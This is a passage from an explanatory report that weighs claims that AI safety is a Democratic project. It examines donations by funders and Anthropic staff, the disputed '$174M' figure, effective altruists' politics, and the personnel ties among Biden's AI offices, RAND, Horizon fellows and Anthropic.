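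Moskovitz has not kept the two interests entirely apart, though. In February 2024 he met Biden at a San Francisco hotel, reportedly to discuss AI safety, and soon afterwards he and Tuna reportedly gave Biden's campaign effort $929,000. Few people worried about AI get to tell a president so in person, and Moskovitz's donations surely helped. But it was their first meeting, and Biden had signed his AI order four months earlier, so the conversation cannot have led to the order.

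### Bankman-Fried, and donors who may not give

Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly a bigger political donor than Moskovitz. The Chronicle of Philanthropy ranked him third among philanthropists by political giving in the 2022 election cycle, with $39 million, behind George Soros and the Republican donor Kenneth Griffin. Nearly all the money he disclosed went to Democrats or groups allied with them.

In November 2022, soon after his exchange collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the cryptocurrency vlogger Tiffany Fong that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats. He said he had kept the Republican gifts "dark" because reporters would have been outraged. Nobody has confirmed the full amount, and gifts made through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit would be hard to trace. He also had a motive to make the claim, since he was facing ruin and could have used friends in both parties.

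Part of the claim is true. Ryan Salame, one of Bankman-Fried's senior executives, gave more than $20 million to Republicans in the same election cycle and pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions with money from Bankman-Fried's companies. Counting Salame's gifts, the group around FTX favoured Democrats by roughly two to one, whereas Bankman-Fried's own filings show nearly all his money going to Democrats. FTX also wanted friendly cryptocurrency rules from whichever party held power, so the gifts to either party are not good evidence about AI safety.

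Two other large funders, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, are probably barred from giving to American candidates. Tallinn is Estonian, and Buterin was born in Russia and grew up in Canada. Federal law forbids foreign citizens to contribute to any American election unless they are permanent residents, and neither man is known to be one. They can still give to American charities. Their absence from the federal records is therefore not evidence of which party they prefer, and an analyst who counts only funders with a donation record will mainly be counting Moskovitz.

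### Who gave the $174 million?

A campaign contribution helps someone win office. A grant pays for a nonprofit's work, and a nonprofit that is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support candidates. An investment buys part of a company and funds its business. Moskovitz has made all three. Besides his $135 million in political gifts, the Bull Moose Project attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving, and he invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Longterm Wiki estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million in those rounds and says that he and Tuna moved $500 million worth of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

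Critics often add these sums together. Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, announced in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that effective altruist groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". His report puts the network's political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that. Two thirds of the $6 billion is grants from Coefficient Giving. Some of those grants went to causes that most people would call left-wing. Capital Research Center counts $207 million for criminal justice reform, although nearly $1 million of that went to the American Conservative Union Foundation. Other grants went to malaria nets and cage-free hens, which are not obviously left-wing, and none of these causes is AI safety.

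The claim that Anthropic "funneled $174M+ to Democrats" is wrong in a different way. It circulated widely in October 2025, during the quarrel between David Sacks and Anthropic. In an article on the site AIgazine, Peter Smith quotes the claim from a commentator called Kambree and repeats it as fact, writing that the company itself "sent" the money.

The $174 million figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, an article about the government's decision in August 2025 to approve Anthropic as an AI supplier. The newspaper attributed the money to Anthropic's "CEO, board members, and investors", but as the story spread, people attributed it to the company itself. The article gives amounts for four people's donations.

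| Donor | Connection to Anthropic | Gifts to Democrats that the Washington Examiner specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | $38 million to a pro-Harris super PAC in 2024 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Director since May 2025 | More than $20 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Investor | $5.6 million in 2020 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | More than $214,000 |

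These add up to about $64 million, which leaves $110 million without a source. The article also names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an investor and Democratic donor, but gives no amount for him. His gifts and Moskovitz's from earlier elections could easily account for the rest, so the total may well be right as a sum of these people's donations.

It is badly misleading as a statement about Anthropic. Amodei is the only person in the table who runs the company, and he gave about one dollar in every 800. Hastings joined the board after making the donations counted here. Bankman-Fried gave his $5.6 million in 2020, before Anthropic was founded in January 2021. (The newspaper says he gave it to Biden's campaign, but nearly all of it must have gone to outside groups, because the law limits an individual to a few thousand dollars per candidate.) If the missing $110 million includes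 Moskovitz's gifts to elect Clinton, the count includes donations made more than four years before the company was founded.

Anthropic could not legally have given this money to Democratic candidates, because federal law bars corporations from contributing to candidates. Its large known political gifts came later. Anthropic (2026) says it gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that the group not use the money to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* had already reported that restriction on the first gift, at a time when most observers assumed the money would buy campaign advertisements.

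Anthropic's chief executive, one director and several investors have personally given Democrats about $174 million over several elections. This shows that prominent Democrats have a financial interest in the company. It does not show that Anthropic's investors as a group favour Democrats, because the article singles out the Democratic donors among them and omits what the others gave.

Amodei was not unusual among AI executives. The same article reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign effort, almost as much as Amodei's lifetime total. Massoglia, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Altman also gave six-figure sums to support Biden and Senate Democrats in 2020.

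Other critics treat an investment as a political tie. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, emphasizes the $580 million funding round that Bankman-Fried led. That money was important to Anthropic early on, but it went from a Democratic donor to a company, and none of it went to the party. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay its customers, so Bankman-Fried no longer has a stake that could give him influence.

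The next version of the argument concerns Anthropic's stock market listing. In *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, a New York Post opinion piece from November, Moynihan (2026) notes that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, possibly worth more than $100 billion. She expects Democrats' "coffers" to fill. However, the pledge is to philanthropy, and charities cannot legally pass the money on to campaigns. The co-founders could fund left-wing charities or give politicians the money they keep, and even a small fraction of such fortunes would matter. The prediction is a reasonable worry, but it should not be counted in a total of what Democrats have received.

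Moynihan supports the prediction with a Bull Moose figure that 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's board, founders and employees have gone to Democrats. Buzzetti's announcement also applies the percentage to Anthropic's people, but the report's summary applies it to the whole $611 million from the wider network, which includes donors such as Reid Hoffman. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried account for less than a third of that total.

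The figure was almost certainly wrong for Anthropic by the time Moynihan repeated it. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. For that gift to fit within the remaining 0.2%, Anthropic's founders, directors and staff would have to have given at least $125 million in total, far more than their known donations.

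Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, and his wife began donating to Republican causes in 2026. None of his few earlier donations went to Republicans. Shultz thinks the change is part of Anthropic's effort to improve relations with the administration. That may be right, so Brown's donations are weak evidence of conservatism inside the company. For the same reason, other donations may not reflect their donors' beliefs either.

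### What employees give

Employees' donations are better evidence about the movement's members than its patrons' fortunes are, though they cover only people who donate. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026. These totaled more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors in a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI's staff had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on safety. Transformer covers AI policy and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but anyone can check its figures against the public filings.

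A later tally, Transformer's *Anthropic*, covers gifts to AI-related candidates and groups and puts the staff total at $5.29 million. Sorting the recipients by party gives a more complicated picture than the 99.8% figure:

- About $780,000 went directly to candidates, every one of them a Democrat.
- Another $890,000 went to outside groups on the Democratic side, mostly one that supported Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York.
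- $105,000 went to Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC in the Public First network.
- About $3.5 million, or two thirds of the total, went to Public First and to AnthroPAC, both of which say they support candidates of either party.

Democrats received 94% of the money that did not go to bipartisan groups. How to count those groups is a matter of judgement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported at AnthroPAC's launch that it would support candidates from both parties, using voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee. Public First also describes itself as bipartisan, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that analysed the filings, found that the group mainly backed Bores in the first half of 2026. A sceptic could reasonably count most of that money as Democratic.

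Six people gave nearly four fifths of the $5.29 million. Amodei's share was a single $1 million gift to Public First, reported in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). His earlier donations had gone to Democratic candidates and committees, so this was a move away from party giving. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, gave $100,000 each to the Public First network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, and the legal maximum to several Democrats. His Republican donation indicates that he cared about more than electing Democrats, but he doesn't look indifferent between the parties either.

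Many of the donations to candidates also went to Democrats running against other Democrats. Bores wrote New York's main AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, a candidate in San Francisco, wrote California's. Both were running for safe Democratic seats, so helping either beat another Democrat would not change the balance of power in Congress. Anthropic's employees also gave to both Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, rivals for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan. That seat is competitive, as is the Colorado district where they supported Manny Rutinel, so the wish to help Democrats win seats may have played a larger part in those donations.

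At OpenAI, the staff and the company's president gave to opposite sides. Mission Local found that 16 employees gave Bores $86,000 and 17 gave Wiener $93,000. Three more put about $405,000 into groups that supported Bores. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future, which spent heavily against Bores, and to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Most of OpenAI's donors are Democratic, but the Brockmans gave about 80 times as much as all of these staff combined. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's workers were "not blindly following what their employers are doing". She said they are hard to replace and so are presumably free to disagree with their bosses in public.

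The same tracker from Transformer records $274,451 in gifts from Google employees to AI-related candidates, about 93% of which went to Democrats. Most of the rest, $18,500, went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. Staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but one engineer gave $250,000 of that to Public First.

Employees of Coefficient Giving have the most one-sided donations. Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving* lists $166,570 from them, all of it for two Democrats, Bores and Wiener. Those two wrote the best-known state AI safety laws, so people who fund AI safety for a living would want to support them whatever their party. The list therefore doesn't show whether the employees gave out of loyalty to the party or to AI safety.

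### How far left is the movement?

Forlini calls effective altruism "a textbook political target for Trump" partly because 70% of its members lean left. That figure comes from the movement's own 2024 survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs and anyone may take. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited everyone who would "broadly identify with effective altruism", or was at all engaged with it, and encouraged people to share the link. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that roughly 1,850 people answered the questions about which causes matter most.

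In *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, 76.6% were on the left and 2.9% on the right. That lean is far too large to be an accident of who happened to reply, though an open survey can miss people who have drifted away or who distrust the organisers. Respondents also live in many countries, and "centre-left" may mean something quite different in Sweden than in Texas.

Americans in general are much less left-wing than effective altruists. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, which surveyed 3,288 adults in late 2024, 6% described their politics as far left, 11% as left and 9% as centre-left. Together they make up 26%, compared with 70% of effective altruists.

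But the average American is the wrong comparison for a group made up mostly of young graduates. Education alone explains only a little of the gap, since about 55% of college graduates voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, compared with 48% of all voters, according to exit polls. Place and profession seem to matter more. Harris won about 80% of the vote in San Francisco. Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* found that 15% of donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, apparently for the 2022 midterms, went to Republicans, a higher share than in the two previous elections.

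One can roughly compare these figures by leaving out centrists, third parties and bipartisan groups and calculating the left or Democratic share of the rest.

| Group | Measure | Left or Democratic share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2022 | How they describe their politics | 96% |
| Anthropic staff, 2025–26 | Money to AI-related candidates and party-aligned groups | 94% |
| Google staff, 2025–26 | Money to AI-related candidates | 93% |
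| Staff of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, apparently 2022 | Money to candidates and political committees | About 85% |
| San Francisco voters, 2024 | Votes for president | 84% |
| US voters, 2024 | Votes for president | 49% |

On these numbers, the movement is about 45 points to the left of the country but only about 10 points to the left of other technology workers. It therefore shares roughly four fifths of its lean with the industry it recruits from.

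The 10 points are less certain than the 45. Survey answers, dollars and votes measure different things, and political donors tend to be more partisan than other people. The Anthropic and Google figures also leave out donations to candidates with no connection to AI. For example, adding Brown's $250,000 to Anthropic's total would lower the Democratic share from 94% to 82%, and adding Anthropic employees' ordinary Democratic donations would raise it again by an unknown amount.

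The movement's members do lean left, by a wide margin. There is much weaker evidence that concern about AI risk attracts people on the left in particular. The extra 10 points could reflect such an attraction, or they could reflect that the politicians who wrote the first AI safety laws were Democrats, which gave people who care about the issue few Republicans to support.

### From a donor's party to a grantee's purpose

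The critics' strongest argument is that the movement depends on one household. A nonprofit that gets most of its budget from Moskovitz and Tuna has good reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody issues instructions. Staff can guess which projects will win a renewal, and a programme officer may favour an applicant from the same social circle. Capital Research Center says Moskovitz has also treated politics as part of his philanthropy, and quotes him writing in 2016 that a Clinton victory would bring America closer to "the world we hope to see". Someone who sees his money that way probably doesn't keep his grants completely separate from his politics.

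The same reasoning would make autism research a Democratic project and the University of Chicago a Republican one, though hardly anyone would call them that. Jim Simons, who is on Inside Philanthropy's list of the biggest givers in 2020, contributed more than $22 million to Democratic super PACs while his foundation paid for research in mathematics and autism. Kenneth Griffin gave over $45 million to Republican groups that year and had earlier given $125 million to the University of Chicago.

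A critic can answer that some AI safety groups, unlike autism researchers, lobby for laws that would bind an entire industry. That is a good answer, and it justifies more suspicion of advocacy than of technical work. A donor's politics could plausibly affect which bills a lobbying group supports. It is harder to see how they could affect whether a model deceives its users in a test that other laboratories can repeat.

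Musk's donations are evidence against inferring a cause's politics from its donors. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group that the Bull Moose report counts as part of the Democratic machine, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for slower AI development. He was also the largest Republican donor of 2024. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave at least $276 million between July and mid-October 2026 to help Republicans in the midterms. Counting Musk as a patron of AI safety would mean that most of the patrons' political money went to Republicans, but it would not make AI safety a Republican project. Musk's other interests, including a rival AI company, explain his politics and some of his statements about AI, just as Moskovitz's opposition to Trump explains his political donations.

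AI safety raised its early money from people who had made fortunes in technology, at a time when most of that industry's donors were Democrats. A movement with those origins would have had mainly Democratic funders whether or not it was partisan, so its funders' party is weak evidence either way. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, made a related point about the risk itself, saying that agreement from some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it".

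Widespread discrimination against Republicans in hiring or grant-making would be stronger evidence for the accusation than all of Moskovitz's donations, since a nonpartisan movement would have little reason for it. Buzzetti alleges that effective altruist organisations "have blocked the hiring of Republicans", but his announcement names no organisation that did so and no Republican who was denied a job.

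## What ties linked Biden's AI offices to AI safety organisations?

Several of Joe Biden's senior AI officials came from a think tank that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded, and a few later worked for or advised Anthropic. Most of their colleagues took jobs elsewhere, so David Sacks was only partly right when he wrote in March 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic. The couple's money also paid for AI advisers in Republican offices.

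### From the White House to Anthropic

At least five people who held posts under Biden later worked for Anthropic, advised it or sat on the trust that helps choose its board. Three of them had previously worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supplied almost all of CSET's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

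| Name | Earlier tie to the movement | Post under Biden | Position at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET | National Security Council and White House science office, March 2021 to June 2022 | Trustee, September to December 2023 |
| Ben Buchanan | Director of CSET's CyberAI project | White House, 2021 to 2025, including as special adviser for AI | Adviser by mid-2025 |
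| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow at CSET | National Security Council, 2021 to 2025 | Head of national security policy since 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | None known | White House economic adviser, then AISI director, February 2024 to February 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments since March 2025 |
| Benjamin Merkel | None known | Liaison to the Senate, January 2024 to January 2025 | Legislative analyst by mid-2025 |

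Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on freedom-of-information records. The act lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying their salaries. In Buchanan's case the government repaid Georgetown monthly, so the money came from taxpayers rather than Moskovitz.

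Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Washington Examiner raises the possibility of a conflict of interest, because Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the limits and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The suggestion seems weak, since Anthropic had barely started when Buchanan entered the White House, and limits on Chinese developers also help all of its American rivals. The newspaper itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

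Chhabra's specialty is also competition with China. He led the development of export controls at the National Security Council, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, and had earlier directed a project on international order at the Brookings Institution. Since joining Anthropic he has become a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning centre at Stanford, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). In Senate testimony for the company, he said the Biden administration "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough" to keep America's lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. A witness for Anthropic had good reason to say this to a Republican Congress, but someone working for the Democratic Party from inside the company would be unlikely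 to volunteer it.

Kelly came from the party's side. She was an economic adviser to Biden and worked on his AI order from the beginning, an official told TIME. As director of the AISI, she oversaw agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). The companies signed in August 2024, and seven months later she was working for Anthropic. A common worry about such moves in any field is that regulators who hope for a job in an industry may go easy on it. Nobody has produced evidence that Kelly did, and her job at Anthropic is to work on public-benefit uses of its models, not on lobbying or testing.

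The Daily Beast, a liberal outlet, drew much the same conclusion as Sacks well before he did. In mid-2025, its article *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* announced, "But now the Dems have their own AI company," citing these hires and the appointment of the Democratic donor Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board. It assigned OpenAI and Elon Musk's company to the Republicans. But a handful of hires is weak evidence of what Biden's AI staff did as a group. When Pirate Wires, which was critical of Biden's policy, looked up 35 of them, it found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to the AI industry. Even if Buchanan, Chhabra, Kelly and Merkel are all among the 35, they make up only about a ninth of the list.

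### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

Only one of the AISI's seven senior leaders in 2024, Paul Christiano, came from an AI safety organisation. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. He also started the frontier model testing work that became METR, an independent evaluation group. Earlier, at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

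In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes four others who joined with him, including an anthropologist who had run research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies, a Stanford political scientist, and a manager from another part of the Commerce Department. But Christiano was to design and run the tests of frontier models, which gave him more influence over the institute's main technical work than his position as one of seven leaders suggests.

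Christiano also had a direct tie to Anthropic, a company he would be testing. He had been one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he gave up the position to join the government. That was the right thing to do, though resigning could hardly have ended his connection to the company immediately. Such ties were hard to avoid because in 2024 very few people had experience of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and nearly all of them had worked for an AI company or for a nonprofit close to one.

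### Who paid for the Horizon fellows?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service used the movement's money to pay for fellows in many more offices. Open Philanthropy effectively created this nonprofit in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how Horizon chooses people who know about AI or biotechnology, trains them in policy work and helps them find a post for one or two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Horizon pays the salary, the host office supervises the work, and many hosts later offer the fellow a permanent job.

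Moskovitz and Tuna are still Horizon's largest identifiable donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 40% came from the couple's organisations and nearly 59% through donor-advised funds, accounts at large charities whose filings do not show which donor was behind a grant. Some of the donor-advised money was probably the couple's too, because the list does not name Open Philanthropy as the source of its first grant.

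On 13 October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the programme to wider public attention. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators who were the main partners on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate. These were the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was planning an AI licensing system with the Republican Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET.

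Politico's sources made two complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and had a senior officer, Luke Muehlhauser, on Anthropic's four-member board. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from bias, loss of privacy and other harms that AI was already causing.

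Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity in that document. Welcoming people who shared the funder's concerns probably affected who applied, though it was not a test of belief.

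Senators' offices insisted that the senators made the decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. These replies are believable, but a fellow who explains AI to a senator with no other expert on staff can have a great deal of influence without making the decisions.

That influence reached both parties. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also took Horizon fellows. Horizon's Republican ties predate the party's control of Washington, since the four senators whom Politico named in 2023 were already split evenly between the parties.

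Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, was one of the later hosts. While his office had a fellow, it worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Many effective altruists favour such controls, and so do Republicans who worry about China's army. Banks's office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill. A source close to Horizon said some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and a few have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

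### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is a nonprofit research institute that works mainly for the federal government. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND takes in over $300 million a year and did not depend on the gift, but the gift was a lot of money for a new programme on AI risk.

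In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, including the rules that made developers report to the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the story and the response of RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, who said RAND exists to do research on important subjects and share it. Hiday had earlier told Politico that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing RAND's conclusions. But RAND did not dispute contributing to the order. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week.

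Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions", rather than helping officials carry out their own priorities. If so, RAND was shaping the administration's aims, which goes beyond the technical drafting help that governments often seek from outsiders.

Jeff Alstott was probably the most important person involved. A RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, he had worked with Matheny in Biden's White House. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate panel. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. Six weeks is very little time for testimony to shape such a long order, so Alstott was more likely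 repeating in public what RAND had already told the White House.

RAND's people did not get everything they wanted from Biden's order, which required reports but no licences. In April 2023 Alstott was circulating a plan to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Republicans also heard Alstott's arguments, and Mitt Romney, then a senator from Utah, said the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

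### What came of the letters from Congress?

Members of both parties objected when NIST, the agency that houses the AISI, planned a research partnership with RAND. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that in December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee, including Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren, asked how the new institute would award its money. They wanted the awards to be made openly and based on scientific merit. NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process", according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

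They objected to the procedure but still wanted the institute to exist. Two months later three of the signers, Lofgren, the Democrat Haley Stevens and the Republican Jay Obernolte, asked for another $10 million for it (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024)). Young, Heinrich and two other senators had made the same request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Young, Heinrich and the House committee had all hosted Horizon fellows, as a critic could point out, but members who already care about AI are also the most likely to want a fellow who understands it.

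Cruz's letters were more hostile. In July 2024 he asked four agencies for lists of borrowed staff, and named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, as billionaires who were paying for them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). He noted that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and suggested that outsiders had done the rest of the work. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he also mentioned more ordinary explanations, such as giving existing employees extra duties. His complaint about secrecy was stronger, because agencies did not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office. In the same letter he objected to Christiano's job at OpenAI, which had ended in 2021, but overlooked his much more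 recent seat on Anthropic's trust.

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny to demand an account of RAND's work on the order. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, mixes sound questions with mistakes. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but it is a foundation that had given money to one of them, and its main donor had invested in another. He described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee, though Matheny had resigned nine months earlier to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also tied the order to a supposed campaign to censor conservatives, citing RAND's government contracts to study disinformation. Those contracts had nothing to do with preventing AI catastrophes.

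That November Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) complains that the centre had lobbied officials and helped to host a conference in San Francisco. After becoming committee chairman in 2025, Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum over its federal grants and its support for what he called left-wing state AI laws.

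None of Cruz's inquiries appears to have produced a public finding of wrongdoing. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason to investigate who wrote it. The details of Buchanan's appointment came out in 2026 through a newspaper's records request, and Cruz's office did not answer when the newspaper asked for comment.

Gizmodo (2026) reported that in June 2026 Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI, Sacks and another White House adviser for a briefing on Chinese influence campaigns against American AI. The next month six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that oppose data centres. In their letter (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026), they name a socialist network funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, but do not mention Open Philanthropy, RAND or Horizon.

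### Capture, party control or scarce experts?

The same careers could mean that the AI safety movement captured a Democratic administration, that the party used the movement, or that officials hired the few specialists they could find.

RAND's part in the order is the best evidence of capture, though "persuasion" is a fairer word. Its staff brought proposals to the White House through former colleagues, with money from a funder that had worried about AI catastrophe for years. Some Democrats resented this. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination and privacy, dismissed the movement's fears as "speculative science fiction". His complaint makes sense if outsiders were diverting the administration from its earlier priorities. But "capture" implies that officials had lost control of their own policy,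 and the order didn't include licensing, which suggests that they hadn't.

There is much less evidence that the party used the movement. Kelly and Merkel, Biden staffers who later joined Anthropic, may well have kept their loyalties. That could give Democrats friends inside one company, but it doesn't explain how the party would have directed researchers and nonprofits while it held the White House. Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which it would not have done if Democrats had controlled it. CSET opened in 2019, when Trump was president, so Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise before it could know that Biden would need it.

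The offices were so ready to accept help because they were short of technology experts. Moran (2026) recalls in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress has lacked its own since 1995, when Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed the office that employed them. Other bodies, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows to fill the gap. Zwetsloot told Politico that government should have permanent experts so that programmes like his "are no longer necessary".

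So many of the available experts had the same funder because Open Philanthropy had spent years and tens of millions of dollars training people in AI policy when few other donors were interested. When officials suddenly needed advice after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, those people were ready. Most likely, then, an administration short of experts hired them from the movement that had trained them and was persuaded by some of their ideas. A Republican president in 2023 would have faced the same shortage and found many of the same people.

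### Trump's hires and departures

Trump's White House recruited its AI advisers mainly from the technology industry. Sacks came from his own venture capital firm. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at the AI company Scale. Buchanan says Trump, like Biden, has used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in AI experts.

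By June 2026 Sacks had left, and Krishnan and the national cyber director's head of policy were about to follow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI action plan, was joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Like Chhabra, Ball went from a White House to an AI company whose business depends partly on the policies he had worked on.

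Anthropic has also recruited from both parties' administrations. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Six months later the company hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked for Barack Obama, to manage its relations with governments (The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

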